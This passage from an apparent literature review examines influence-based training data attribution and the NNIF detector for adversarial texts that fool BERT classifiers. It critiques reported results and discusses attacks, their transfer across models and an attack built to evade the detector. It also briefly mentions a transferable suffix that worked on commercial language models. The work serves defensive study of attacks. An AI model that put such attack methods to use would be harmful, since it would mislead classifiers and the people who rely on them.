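The random seed is another source of doubt. Karthikeyan and Søgaard measured how much the scores vary between training runs, though they worked with pictures of handwritten characters. They trained a small network to distinguish two characters, using 1,000 training images for the digits 0 and 1 and about 800 for the letters A and B. They then changed one aspect of training at a time and compared the scores that each pair of runs gave to the same training images. These are the rank correlations for the digits:

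| What they compared between runs | New starting parameters | New order of examples | New batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual effect of removing an example | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Influence functions | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| TracIn, using saved stages of training | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Even the actual effect of removing an image was hardly consistent from one run to the next. These classifiers were 95–100% accurate, so most single images probably had almost no effect and the measured differences were mainly noise. The most influential images were somewhat more consistent. With new starting parameters, the top tenth by influence function overlapped by 26%, versus 10% expected by chance.

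TracIn's high correlations do not show that it is accurate. A method that mainly measures the similarity between examples would also give stable scores, whether or not the similar examples affected the prediction. Karthikeyan and Søgaard therefore planted harmful examples in the training data and tested which methods could find them. Some of the most stable methods did worst. Karthikeyan and Søgaard recommend averaging scores over several trained models, which made the scores more stable and worked best with TracIn.

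Averaging influence estimates across models helps show which training examples are usually harmful, but it can hide the cause of an error that only one model makes. When Liu and colleagues retrained BERT with a different seed, many word-level errors disappeared. The training examples alone can't explain those errors, because the same examples also produced a model that didn't make them.

### Following the whole training run

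*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) separates predicting the average outcome across training runs from predicting the outcome of a single run. If the seed varies, a prediction's expected squared error is its squared distance from the average outcome plus the variance between runs, and no attribution method can reduce that variance. Suppose removing a review from the training data raises the loss on a text that fools the classifier by 0.02 on average, and the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2. Measuring the effect with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 800 independent runs with the review and 800 without it.

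MAGIC fixes the starting parameters, the order of the examples and every other random choice. The trained model then depends only on the weight given to each training example, so one can ask how this particular model would have changed with different data. MAGIC computes the exact rate at which the test loss changes with each example's weight by applying the chain rule backwards through every training step. Training does not have to reach a minimum of the loss, and the method does not use an inverse Hessian.

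A model with one parameter shows that a training example's influence can depend on the order of training, which Koh and Liang's formula leaves out. The parameter *θ* starts at 0, the loss is ½(*θ* − *z*)², and each step subtracts 0.1 times the gradient. If the model trains first on the number 10, with weight *w*, and then on the number 2, the parameter is *w* after the first step and 0.9*w* + 0.2 after the second. The influence of the 10 on the final parameter is 0.9, and removing it (changing *w* from 1 to 0) lowers the result from 1.1 to 0.2. If the 2 comes first, the final value is 0.98*w* + 0.2 and the influence is 0.98.

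Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random 1% subsets of the training data. On a ResNet-9 image classifier, MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. On Gemma-2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters that was fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance. Although Gemma generates text rather than classifying it, this is the best evidence here that influence estimates can accurately trace a fine-tuned transformer's predictions to its fine-tuning data.

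The method requires smooth training, meaning that small changes in the weights produce small changes in the influence. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training procedures are not smooth and need modification first. A high score for random subsets also does not guarantee accurate predictions for a group of examples that all push the model the same way, because removing such a group may change the model too much for a linear estimate.

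MAGIC also needs a separate backward pass through training for every test prediction, and each pass takes about as much computation as training the model. This is manageable for a few fooled texts but demanding for thousands. Chen and colleagues reduce the computation by using each pass to calculate scores for a weighted combination of many predictions. They then estimate each prediction's scores from these combined scores, which should work best when many predictions depend on the training data in similar ways. One version of their method, MAGE, estimates the scores themselves, and another, SPELL, predicts the effect of removing data. Both did better than the existing alternatives on a ResNet-9 and on a language model with 92 million parameters.

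### What gradient similarity responds to

TracIn and many other methods that need little compute rely on gradient similarity alone. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested whether this similarity reflects the task or only the form of the answer. They rewrote each of five question-answering benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false, a choice of four letters, or structured data. This gave 35 datasets in which task and format varied independently.

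Across eight language models, gradients from different benchmarks with the same kind of answer format had an average cosine of about 0.4, while gradients from the same benchmark in different kinds of format had an average cosine of about 0. These averages used 64 examples from each dataset and were corrected for how much the gradients varied within a dataset. The pattern was already there early in pretraining. It also appeared in the choices of LESS, a method that selects training data by gradient similarity. For a multiple-choice target, LESS picked examples answered with a letter 3.7 times as often as their share of the pool would predict.

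This result doesn't carry over directly to a BERT classifier, because the classifier's training examples all have the same answer format, a class label. Kim and colleagues also didn't test scores that use the Hessian. *Steering by Influence* argues that including the Hessian favours examples related to a specific concept over directions that disturb the model broadly, so including it might weaken the effect of format.

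Shared misspellings could make influence estimates misleading in classification too. If the most influential training examples for an altered review also contain misspellings, their gradients may resemble the review's because of the misspellings and not because those examples affected what BERT learned about sentiment. One could test this by adding misspellings to training reviews, without changing their content or labels, and checking whether their influence scores rise.

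### How far the methods agree

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, compared 12 ways of scoring training examples. Four used gradients, three used the model's internal states, two used separate models that turn texts into vectors, and three used shared words. The researchers fine-tuned seven language models on each of five datasets and scored 1,000 training documents for each pairing of model and dataset.

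Methods that use different kinds of information mostly disagreed. The rank correlation between gradient-based scores and scores from separate text-embedding models was negligible. The researchers also tested how well one method's scores predict which of two documents another method ranks higher, where guessing is right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same kind. For methods of different kinds, it exceeded 65% only when one used shared words and the other used text embeddings.

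The average rank correlation between ordinary gradient similarity and Hessian-based influence was negligible, yet each method's scores were good at predicting which of two documents the other ranked higher. A difference in sign could explain this. The prediction test fits a separate one-variable regression for each test input, and the regression can reverse the order of the documents. If the two rankings match for some inputs and are opposite for others, accuracy is high for both groups, but the correlations cancel out when averaged. In that case, the two methods would often differ on which examples are helpful and which are harmful.

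These results concern text generation, and Schoenegger and Roth warn that results may differ on simpler classification tasks. They note that Pezeshkpour and colleagues found considerably higher correlations in an earlier comparison on BERT, especially between certain gradient-based and Hessian-based methods. Similarity-based and gradient-based scores agreed only modestly in that study too. Neither kind of agreement shows which ranking is correct, because two methods can share the same error.

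### What fine-tuning data cannot reveal

Even a perfect estimator misses the effect of pretraining when it scores only the fine-tuning examples. BERT starts fine-tuning with parameters from pretraining, which already determine how it represents "adequate" or the fragments of "warDmth". MAGIC differentiates through training from a fixed starting state, so it measures the effect of the fine-tuning data given that state. In Han and colleagues' test, eight of BERT's twelve layers were frozen at their pretrained parameters, so no fine-tuning example could have changed them.

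Suppose pretraining gave a misspelled word a representation close to those of words for dislike, and fine-tuning then trained the last layer to associate such representations with negative reviews. The influence scores will list ordinary negative reviews as the examples that support the error. This can be accurate, because the model might have answered differently without those reviews. But the model learned something correct from them, and the error comes from the representation it already had. The scores don't reveal this, since some fine-tuning example will always rank first, whatever the cause of the error.

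Fine-tuning different pretrained models on the same data is one way to look for such faults. Liu and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. BART correctly classified 82.9% of the misspelled reviews that had fooled BERT, while the retrained BERT correctly classified only 36.6% of them. Most of these errors therefore depended on something that the two BERT models shared and BART did not. It could be the pretraining data, but BART also has a different design and splits words into pieces differently.

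Tracing a weakness to pretraining would require influence scores for the pretraining texts. Grosse and colleagues computed such scores for large language models, but they used them to explain text the models had generated. For a fine-tuned classifier, one would have to follow the effect of each pretraining text through both pretraining and fine-tuning.

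## Comparing influential training examples with nearest neighbours

Cohen and colleagues' detector, Nearest Neighbor Influence Functions (NNIF), identifies adversarial images by comparing the most influential training examples with the input's nearest neighbours. Earlier work had found that a network's prediction usually agrees with the labels of the nearest neighbours in its last layers. They therefore expected the training images that support a prediction to be among the neighbours of an ordinary image. They expected the two groups to overlap less for an adversarial image, because an attack has to push the image into a region where the wrong training images determine the prediction.

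### How NNIF works

NNIF handles each input in four steps.

1. Compute the influence score of every training example on the input, and keep the *M* most helpful and the *M* most harmful.
2. Sort all the training examples by their straight-line distance from the input, using the representations at the penultimate layer.
3. For each of the 2*M* examples from the first step, record its distance from the input and its rank in the sorted list.
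4. Give the resulting 4*M* numbers to a logistic regression, which decides whether the input is adversarial.

Training the logistic regression requires running the first three steps on a set of ordinary inputs and their altered copies. The ranks and distances can come from several layers instead of one.

Suppose *M* is 2. For an ordinary review, the two most helpful training reviews might have ranks 3 and 8 and distances 1.1 and 1.3, while the two most harmful have ranks 900 and 950 and distances 6.0 and 6.2. For an altered copy, the two most helpful might have ranks 400 and 520 and distances 3.9 and 4.2. The logistic regression can then learn to treat distant helpful examples as a sign of an attack.

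Cohen and colleagues found this gap empirically, without deriving it. The influence formula does not obviously explain it. Each score includes a similarity between the input and the training example, so the helpful examples for an adversarial image should still resemble it. One possible cause is that the image has only just crossed the decision boundary, so many of its nearest neighbours still belong to its original class. Those neighbours are mostly harmful to the new prediction, so the helpful examples are further down the list of neighbours. In that case, an unaltered image close to the boundary would show the same pattern.

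### Results on images

Cohen and colleagues attacked ResNet-34, an image network, on the datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They trained each detector on about 1,000 held-out images and tested it on about 10,000 others, leaving out images that the network misclassified without an attack. They also turned Papernot and McDaniel's method, which uses the neighbours' labels, into a detector called DkNN.

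The table gives the AUC for two of the six attacks. Deepfool moves an image just across the nearest decision boundary it can find, and CW searches for the smallest successful change.

| AUC (%) | CIFAR-10, Deepfool | CIFAR-10, CW | CIFAR-100, Deepfool | CIFAR-100, CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DkNN | 95.8 | 96.9 | 76.7 | 93.8 |
| LID | 95.8 | 97.8 | 51.6 | 67.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 97.5 | 96.5 | 62.1 | 74.4 |
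| NNIF | 99.3 | 99.5 | 77.2 | 96.5 |

Across all six attacks and three datasets, NNIF had the highest AUC in 14 of 18 cases and tied for the highest in another. On CIFAR-100, only DkNN came close to it in the cases shown. LID and the Mahalanobis score measure how unusual an image is, whichever class the network assigns it to, whereas DkNN and NNIF measure whether the training data near the image support a particular class. This difference may explain why DkNN and NNIF do better when there are many classes.

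Cohen and colleagues then tested each of the four kinds of number separately on CIFAR-10, using only the penultimate layer. The FGSM attack takes a single step along the gradient, and the JSMA attack changes only a few pixels.

| AUC (%) using | FGSM | JSMA | Deepfool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances to helpful examples | 84.19 | 97.41 | 99.79 | 97.27 |
| Ranks of helpful examples | 64.85 | 85.27 | 98.27 | 81.91 |
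| Distances to harmful examples | 78.99 | 83.23 | 82.11 | 89.97 |
| Ranks of harmful examples | 51.40 | 51.93 | 66.14 | 53.14 |
| All four | 87.75 | 97.67 | 99.82 | 99.05 |

The distances to the helpful examples account for nearly all of NNIF's success in detecting Deepfool attacks, and most of its success against the other attacks. This fits poorly with the idea behind NNIF, because only the ranks compare the influential examples with the nearest neighbours. A distance measures how far a helpful example is from the input, regardless of how many other training examples are closer. Against FGSM and CW, the ranks of the helpful examples were much less useful than their distances.

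Helpful examples probably come mainly from the predicted class. If so, the distance to them is partly a distance to that class, which can be measured without influence functions. At the same layer, the Mahalanobis detector, which uses the distance to the nearest class mean, had an AUC of 96.80% for FGSM, 98.95% for JSMA, 96.49% for Deepfool and 96.96% for CW. It did better than the distances to helpful examples on FGSM and JSMA, slightly worse on CW and clearly worse on Deepfool. A stricter test would replace the helpful examples with random training images from the predicted class and measure how much accuracy the detector loses.

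### Unseen attacks and attackers who know the detector

A detector trained on one attack might learn something that only that attack produces. Cohen and colleagues trained detectors on FGSM and tested them on five other attacks. PGD takes many small steps along the gradient, and EAD is a variant of CW that favours changing fewer pixels. These are the results for NNIF on CIFAR-10.

| AUC (%) after training on FGSM | FGSM | JSMA | Deepfool | CW | PGD | EAD |
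|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate layer only | 87.75 | 94.81 | 97.98 | 98.98 | 93.94 | 86.95 |
| All layers | 99.96 | 92.76 | 79.84 | 84.44 | 81.66 | 70.02 |

With the penultimate layer alone, NNIF transferred better than the other detectors to every new attack except JSMA, on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, using all the layers made it almost perfect on FGSM but worse on the five new attacks. No detector that used all the layers was consistently the best across the three datasets. The detector apparently relied on traces in the lower layers that are specific to FGSM. A very high score on a known attack therefore does not prove that the detector has found a general property of fooled inputs. Tonni and Dras did not repeat this transfer test on text.

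Cohen and colleagues also designed an attack against NNIF. It changes an image to make the network misclassify it, while keeping its representation close to those of the training images that were most helpful for the original. On CIFAR-10, NNIF's detection accuracy fell only from 91.95% to 90.81%. On SVHN it fell from 94.65% to 75.21%, although the attack fooled the network on fewer than half of the images. The test is weaker than it looks, because NNIF measures the distance to the examples helpful for the altered image, and these can be quite different from the ones the attack targeted.

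### NNIF on BERT

Tonni and Dras applied NNIF to BERT with the same two tasks and two attacks as before. For each combination of task and attack, they describe a set of 5,000 texts that BERT classified correctly and 5,000 adversarial texts. They trained the detectors on 80% of these texts and tested them on the remaining 2,000. The set for word-level changes on MultiNLI was probably smaller, since they list only 3,240 successful alterations for that combination.

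They used *M* = 500 and took the ranks and distances from a single layer, so the logistic regression had 2,000 inputs for each text: a rank and a distance for each of 500 helpful and 500 harmful training examples.

NNIF was compared with LID, MDRE, the Mahalanobis score and four detectors that work on the words. DISP looks for suspicious words and tries to restore the originals. FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms and checks whether the model's confidence changes. RSV replaces random words with synonyms many times and combines the resulting predictions by voting. SHAP trains a classifier on estimates of how much each part of the input contributes to the prediction. FGWS and RSV handle only word-level attacks.

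| Detection accuracy (%) | IMDB, character-level | IMDB, word-level | MultiNLI, character-level | MultiNLI, word-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISP | 89.4 | 77.1 | 75.0 | 61.4 |
| FGWS | – | 75.5 | – | 61.1 |
| RSV | – | 88.8 | – | 60.5 |
| SHAP | 81.2 | 76.4 | 61.4 | 69.7 |
| LID | 81.4 | 67.5 | 70.4 | 58.4 |
| MDRE | 84.6 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 62.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 91.7 | 81.5 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| NNIF | 100.0 | 89.9 | 74.5 | 73.5 |

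NNIF comes first in three columns and a close second in the other. Its lead over RSV on word-level changes to reviews is small enough to be due to chance, and so is DISP's lead over NNIF on character-level changes to MultiNLI pairs. The DISP figures come from Liu and colleagues, who had more data to train it on.

NNIF's advantage over the other methods that use representations is much larger. On word-level changes to MultiNLI pairs, it was 11 points more accurate than the best of them. LID, MDRE and the Mahalanobis score all describe a text's position among the training data, which suggests that the influence scores add information beyond position. But Tonni and Dras did not test the four kinds of number separately, so it's unclear whether the distances to helpful examples account for most of NNIF's accuracy on text, as they do on images.

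Larger values of *M* generally gave better results. Accuracy eventually levelled off on IMDB, but on MultiNLI it still seemed to be rising at *M* = 500. Tonni and Dras contrast this with the image experiments, where values as small as 30 worked better. The contrast applies mainly to CIFAR-100, where Cohen and colleagues chose values between 30 and 50. On CIFAR-10, they chose values from 50 to 500, depending on the attack.

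### Most of the training data left out

To save time, Tonni and Dras computed influence scores for only 6,000 randomly chosen training examples. This is 30% of BERT's 20,000 IMDB training reviews, but only 2% of its 314,162 MultiNLI training pairs. Even with this smaller sample, scoring the 6,000 examples for each of 10,000 texts would take about six weeks on one graphics card at the speed that Han and colleagues reported.

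A detector can work with a sample of the training examples, since it only has to find a difference between altered and unaltered texts. Sampling is a bigger problem for someone who wants to explain an error. A random sample of this size contains about 150 of the 500 training examples that most help a prediction on IMDB, but only 9 or 10 of the 500 on MultiNLI. If one mislabelled MultiNLI pair had taught BERT to make a particular mistake, the sample would have a 2% chance of including that pair.

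For MultiNLI, the 500 "most helpful" examples in the sample correspond roughly to the 26,000 most helpful in the whole training set. Many of them probably have little effect on the prediction. MultiNLI may have needed a larger *M* because averaging over more examples reduces the noise from individual ones.

Cohen and colleagues also sampled the training set, but only for the test images, where they scored 10,000 of 49,000 training images. They used the full training set to prepare the detector's training data.

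### The influential examples for one altered pair

Tonni and Dras list the three most helpful and three most harmful training pairs for four altered MultiNLI texts. One of these texts is the pair about metonymy, in which the attack changed "figure of speech" to "digit of speech" and BERT's answer changed from entailment to contradiction. NNIF correctly flagged this text as adversarial. The table summarises the text's most influential training pairs.

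| | Premise | Hypothesis | Neighbour rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful 1 | The speaker's women friends are anguishing over some choices | The speaker has no women friends | 2,185 |
| Helpful 2 | Jon shouts to Vrenna and kicks a barrel open | Jon told Vrenna what to do | 4,956 |
| Helpful 3 | Electricity leaps out of the speaker's gauntlet | The gauntlet was magical and electricity jumped out | 5,473 |
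| Harmful 1 | Examining the parts of a definition may clarify a distinction | Ignoring them may clarify it | 4,308 |
| Harmful 2 | Promotional material given to travelling service members belongs to the government | It belongs to the government even after it is handed out | 5,819 |
| Harmful 3 | An emergency department sees far more patients with alcohol problems than family medicine does | Family medicine does not treat alcohol problems | 2,221 |

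None of the helpful pairs is about figures of speech, digits or naming things. The first harmful pair at least mentions a definition, and its two sentences differ by one word. A reader learns almost nothing from this list about why "digit" misled BERT.

The ranks are almost certainly positions among the 6,000 sampled pairs, because all 24 ranks that Tonni and Dras report for the four texts are below 6,000. If helpful pairs were ranked at random, their average rank would be about 3,000. The 12 helpful pairs have an average rank of 3,408 and the 12 harmful ones 2,778, but differences of this size are common in such small random samples. So in these four cases, the most helpful examples were no closer to the altered text than expected by chance.

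This would support the theory behind NNIF if the helpful examples for the unaltered versions had much lower ranks, but Tonni and Dras don't report those ranks. Because the sample contains only 2% of the training data, the helpful examples for the original metonymy pair might also rank in the thousands, in which case the attack would have changed nothing.

In one of the four cases, NNIF failed to detect the attack. The premise is about a computer company's price guarantee to its distributors, and the altered text contains more than a dozen misspellings. The three most helpful pairs for this text have ranks 2,373, 4,706 and 925. Their average, 2,668, is lower than in any of the three cases that NNIF detected. The theory predicts this, but three ranks per text are far too few to show a pattern.

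The pair about promotional material is also the second most harmful example for another altered text, which is about storing words in a temporary dictionary. The two altered texts have little in common, so the pair may rank highly for both simply because BERT fits it badly.

### The label used for an altered text

NNIF was 100% accurate on misspelled reviews, making no mistakes on about 2,000 test texts. Such a result is a reason to check whether the detector had information that it wouldn't have in practice, possibly from the label used to compute the influence scores.

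Suppose BERT's representations lie along a line, with most negative reviews near −3 and most positive ones near +3. The helpful training examples for an unaltered positive review at +3 are close to it. An attack then moves the review to −1, and BERT classifies it as negative. The helpful examples are now mostly negative reviews about 2 units away if the influence scores use the predicted label, or mostly positive reviews about 4 units away if they use the correct label.

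In this example, using the correct label doubles the distance that reveals the attack. It also indirectly reveals whether BERT was right, because the helpful examples are close when the correct label matches BERT's prediction and far away when it doesn't. Since BERT was right about every unaltered text in the detection data and wrong about every altered one, a detector could reach perfect accuracy just by recognising BERT's mistakes. Such a detector would be useless in practice, because nobody knows the correct label of a new text in advance.

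Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem because their implementation uses the network's predicted label for both original and altered images. Tonni and Dras started from that implementation but took the influence calculation from Han and colleagues, who also used the predicted label to explain predictions. The predicted label is therefore the more likely choice, but Tonni and Dras do not say which label they used.

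The printed cases give mixed evidence on whether training pairs are helpful or harmful to the correct label or to the predicted one. The cases don't include the training pairs' labels, but one can usually guess them. In the metonymy case, BERT predicted contradiction and the correct label was entailment. Two of the three helpful pairs look like entailments and two of the three harmful ones look like contradictions, which fits the correct label better. In the case about the temporary dictionary, BERT predicted neutral and the correct label was entailment. All three harmful pairs look like entailments, which fits the predicted label better.

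NNIF's detection accuracy of only about 74% on MultiNLI also suggests that the correct label did not leak into the scores, since a leak would probably have produced very high accuracy there too. A leak could still have occurred if the small sample made the MultiNLI scores too noisy for the detector to exploit it. This uncertainty matters most for the perfect score on IMDB.

Reversing the sign of the scores would swap the printed lists of helpful and harmful examples but would not change NNIF's accuracy, because the logistic regression receives both groups.

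### Originals and their altered copies in the same test

How Tonni and Dras split the detection data could also have affected the results. They do not say whether they kept each original text and its altered copy together in either the training or the test set. If they split the texts at random, about 80% of the test texts had their counterpart in the training data.

Training a detector on the originals of the altered texts it is tested on could raise its measured accuracy. Suppose that the detector's score is a weighted sum of its 2,000 numbers, that it flags a text as adversarial if the score is above 0, and that an attack raises any text's score by 2. Most originals score −1, so their altered copies score +1. But one review has an unusual subject and scores −2.5, so its altered copy scores −0.5 and the detector misses it. If the original had been in the training data, training might have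 adjusted the weights until it scored about −1. The altered copy would then score about +1, and the detector would catch it because it had been trained on the original.

The effect can also go the other way. Suppose training has moved a review's score to −1 and the attack raises it by only 0.5. The altered copy then scores −0.5, and the detector misses it partly because it has learned to treat that review as harmless. A mixed split would therefore tend to help where the attack leaves a strong and consistent trace, as misspellings in reviews probably do, and might hurt on MultiNLI. The logistic regression has considerable freedom to fit individual texts, since it is trained on 8,000 texts with 2,000 numbers each.

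Cohen and colleagues drew the detector's training and test images from separate sets, so each original and its altered copy stayed in the same set. Repeating the text experiments with such a split and the predicted label would settle both questions. A limited literature search found no such replication and no later work that applies NNIF to text.

### Whether the examples for original and altered texts separate

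Tonni and Dras also tested whether influential examples distinguish original from altered texts better than nearest neighbours do. They collected the most influential training examples for each of 1,000 original texts and its altered version. They projected the representations of these examples onto a plane with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep nearby points together. They then trained a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a wide gap between two groups, to tell from a point's position which of the two texts it belonged to. They did the same with the nearest neighbours, using the top 100 points in both cases.

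| Average accuracy (%) of the separation | Influential examples | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, character-level | 68.8 | 56.3 |
| IMDB, word-level | 78.1 | 56.4 |
| MultiNLI, character-level | 64.0 | 56.3 |
| MultiNLI, word-level | 56.0 | 56.3 |

Influential training examples did better than nearest neighbours in three cases, by statistically significant margins. There was no difference for word-level changes on MultiNLI, and Tonni and Dras conclude that NNIF succeeds there by combining the two.

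An accuracy of 56% probably means no separation. Tonni and Dras tried up to 80 settings for each support vector machine and kept the best, which raises the score above 50% even if the points are mixed at random. This selection alone would explain why the four scores for nearest neighbours are nearly identical despite the different tasks and attacks. If so, neither kind of example separates altered MultiNLI pairs from the originals after word-level changes.

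Using t-SNE makes the other scores harder to interpret. It mainly preserves which points are close together, so the gap between two groups on the plot can be misleading, and the layout can change with the t-SNE settings and the random start. Groups that are distinct in 768 dimensions may overlap on the plot, and a single group may break into several clumps. Although Tonni and Dras describe the separation as linear, the classifier settings included curved boundaries, which can pick out separate clumps. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the two groups lie on opposite sides of a line.

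Running the same test on the full representations would not be enough, because a straight boundary can almost always divide 100 points in 768 dimensions perfectly, whatever their labels. One would have to train the classifier on some of the points and test it on the rest, or compare the distances within and between the two groups.

Influential examples might also separate simply because the predicted label changed. If the scores use that label, the examples that help a positive review are mostly positive, and those that help its altered copy, which BERT classifies as negative, are mostly negative. The two sets then come from different classes, which BERT's training has pushed apart. Two unaltered reviews with opposite labels would probably separate just as well. A comparison with such reviews would show how much of the 78% is due to the attack and how much to the changed prediction.

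The nearest neighbours don't depend on any label. If the attack had moved a review deep into the negative class, its new neighbours would be negative reviews and should also separate from the old ones. Their low separation score suggests that the original and altered reviews have neighbours in much the same area, although the projection onto a plane may have hidden a real difference. This would fit an altered review that has only just crossed the decision boundary.

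The separation scores also do not predict how well NNIF detects each attack. On IMDB, the influential examples separated more clearly for word-level changes (78.1%) than for character-level changes (68.8%), yet NNIF detected 89.9% of the word-level cases and 100% of the character-level ones. Something other than separation must explain the perfect score on character-level changes.

The separation test also compares the helpful examples of one text with those of another, so it does not test the claim on which NNIF is based. Cohen and colleagues claimed that an input's helpful examples are among its nearest neighbours if the input is ordinary and further away if it is adversarial. Testing this on text would require comparing the average neighbour rank of the helpful examples for the 5,000 originals with that for the 5,000 altered texts. Tonni and Dras had to compute these ranks for their detector,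 but they report neither average.

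## Whether different adversarial examples exploit the same weaknesses

An explanation of one error is more useful if it also covers others. Adversarial examples could share a weakness in several ways, and each calls for different evidence:

- One altered text may fool several models. To show this, one tests the text on models that the attacker did not use and checks that its correct label still holds.
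- One feature, such as a word or phrase, may mislead a model on many inputs. To show this, one adds the feature to many texts, or removes it, and records how often the answer changes.
- The same training examples may lie behind many errors. They would then have to rank among the most influential for adversarial texts more often than for comparable unaltered ones.

An adversarial example that fools two models can exploit a different weakness in each. A detector that transfers from one attack to another shows that the attacks leave similar traces, but not that they exploit the same weakness.

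### Texts that fool more than one model

Liu and colleagues tested XLNet, BART, RoBERTa and a second BERT, trained with a different seed, on the texts that had fooled the first BERT. Tonni and Dras reprint the accuracies for the character-level and word-level attacks. Subtracting each accuracy from 100% gives the share of texts that also fooled that model.

| Share misclassified (%) | Second BERT | XLNet | BART | RoBERTa |
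|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, all unaltered test texts | 7.1 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| IMDB, character-level | 63.4 | 42.3 | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| IMDB, word-level | 30.0 | 20.8 | 15.8 | 12.9 |
| IMDB, phrase-level | 81.7 | 67.1 | 69.9 | 67.8 |
| MultiNLI, all unaltered test texts | 18.0 | 13.7 | 15.5 | 13.3 |
| MultiNLI, character-level | 51.5 | 33.3 | 35.4 | 29.0 |
| MultiNLI, word-level | 31.4 | 31.3 | 37.0 | 29.3 |
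| MultiNLI, phrase-level | 72.1 | 63.0 | 66.8 | 61.0 |

The rows for unaltered texts are only a rough baseline because they cover the whole test set, while the other rows cover only texts on which the attack succeeded. The first BERT had classified the originals of those texts correctly, which suggests that they were easy, although the attack's success suggests that some were borderline. A proper baseline would be each model's error rate on those originals.

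On IMDB, misspellings mostly exploit a weakness of BERT. They fooled the second BERT more than four times as often as RoBERTa, whose accuracy fell only from 95.3% on unaltered reviews to 86.1%. RoBERTa and BART split words into pieces in the same way, which may be why both resisted. But when Tuck and Verma aimed a character-level attack at RoBERTa itself, it succeeded often enough to supply a detector with training data, so RoBERTa is also vulnerable to misspellings, though mostly through different weaknesses from those that an attack on BERT exploits.

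On the word-level adversarial examples from MultiNLI, the second BERT's accuracy was 68.6%, about the same as XLNet's and higher than BART's 63.0%. If the attack had mainly exploited something peculiar to BERT, the second BERT should have made the most errors, as it did on IMDB. So either all the models share a weakness, or many of the substitutions changed the correct answer.

One pair that Tonni and Dras print fits both readings. The premise is that a program can store words in temporary memory, and the hypothesis is that one can "store words in a temporary dictionary". The attack replaced "store" in the hypothesis with "shopping", and BERT's answer changed from entailment to neutral. "It's possible to shopping words" is ungrammatical, so "neutral" is a defensible answer that any good model might give. But the edit also removed a word that the premise and hypothesis shared. If all the models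 rely on shared words, as Han and colleagues found that BERT does, removing one would cause errors even if the replacement were a perfect synonym.

The error rates don't show which of the two readings is right, because they don't show whether the models failed on the same texts. About 1% of the word-level MultiNLI pairs would fool all four models if their errors were independent, and 29% would if the errors overlapped as much as possible. To decide between the readings, one would have to find the pairs that fool every model and ask people to label them without seeing the originals. Pairs to which people still give the original label would be evidence of a shared weakness.

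The phrase-level attack, which translates a text into other languages and back, transferred best. Even the models other than BERT misclassified about two-thirds of the altered reviews. If translation had only made the reviews less clear, we would expect an error rate closer to the half that guessing produces. A common cause must therefore have led the models to the opposite label. Translation could have changed what the reviews meant, although in the one example that Liu and colleagues print, the review still says that the two misfits are "beautiful" together.

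Comparing adversarial edits with random ones helps show whether the attacker's choice of words matters. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) tested synonym substitutions on Yelp reviews. Substitutions chosen to fool one model lowered the accuracy of other models more than random substitutions did, so the damage done by any edit doesn't explain all of the transfer. However, the attacker keeps whichever substitutions change the model's answer, and these may tend to be the ones that change the review's meaning.

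Attempts to make texts that transfer better have the same problem. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes how Yuan and colleagues searched for a set of text classifiers that would yield highly transferable examples when attacked together. Other researchers optimised a single suffix against several language models at once, and it also worked on closed commercial models. These results suggest that attacks on one model often miss the weaknesses it shares with others. For classifiers, however, a text will also fool a whole set of good models if the attack has changed its correct label, so selecting for transfer may also select for mislabelled texts.

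Repairing texts can also show how much attacks have in common. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) presents ATINTER, a program that learned to rewrite film-review sentences so that attacks on BERT no longer worked. Without further training, it raised the accuracy of RoBERTa, DistilBERT and ALBERT on sentences altered by TextFooler by 16.6% on average, and lowered their accuracy on unaltered sentences by less than 1%. It helped RoBERTa even more than BERT. One explanation the paper offers is that attacks on the same dataset make similar changes. The models may still fail on these similar changes for different reasons, since replacing an odd word with a common one would help any of them.

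### Useful features that an attacker can manipulate

Models may share weaknesses because they learn the same unreliable clues from the same data. In 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that many patterns in a dataset predict the label well but are easy to alter without changing the true class. They called these patterns non-robust features. Using them improves a model's accuracy on ordinary data, so other models trained on similar data would tend to learn them too, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between models.

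Their best-known experiment trains a new network on adversarial images whose labels look wrong to a person. For example, an attacker alters a picture of a dog until a network classifies it as a cat, and the picture enters the new training set labeled "cat". The new network still classifies ordinary images correctly, so the alterations must have contained information that also helps to identify real cats. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) sets out to explain this finding, among other results.

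One could run the same experiment on text by altering positive reviews until BERT calls them negative and negative reviews until BERT calls them positive, then training a new classifier on the altered reviews with BERT's wrong predictions as the labels. If the new classifier did better than chance on ordinary reviews, the attacker's substitutions would have to carry statistical information about sentiment. If it did much worse than chance, it would have learned from the words that the attack left alone.

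A non-robust feature of text could be a single word. Suppose "nobody" appears in 1,000 hypotheses of an inference dataset, and 900 of these contradict their premises. A model that predicts "contradiction" for every hypothesis containing "nobody" will be right on 90% of them. An attacker can exploit this by adding the word to a hypothesis that follows from its premise, as long as this doesn't change the hypothesis's meaning.

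Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, tried to remove such features from text classifiers. An information bottleneck trains a representation *Z* to reveal as much as possible about the label *Y* and as little as possible about the input *X*. In its usual form, training maximises

*I*(*Z*; *Y*) − *β* *I*(*Z*; *X*)

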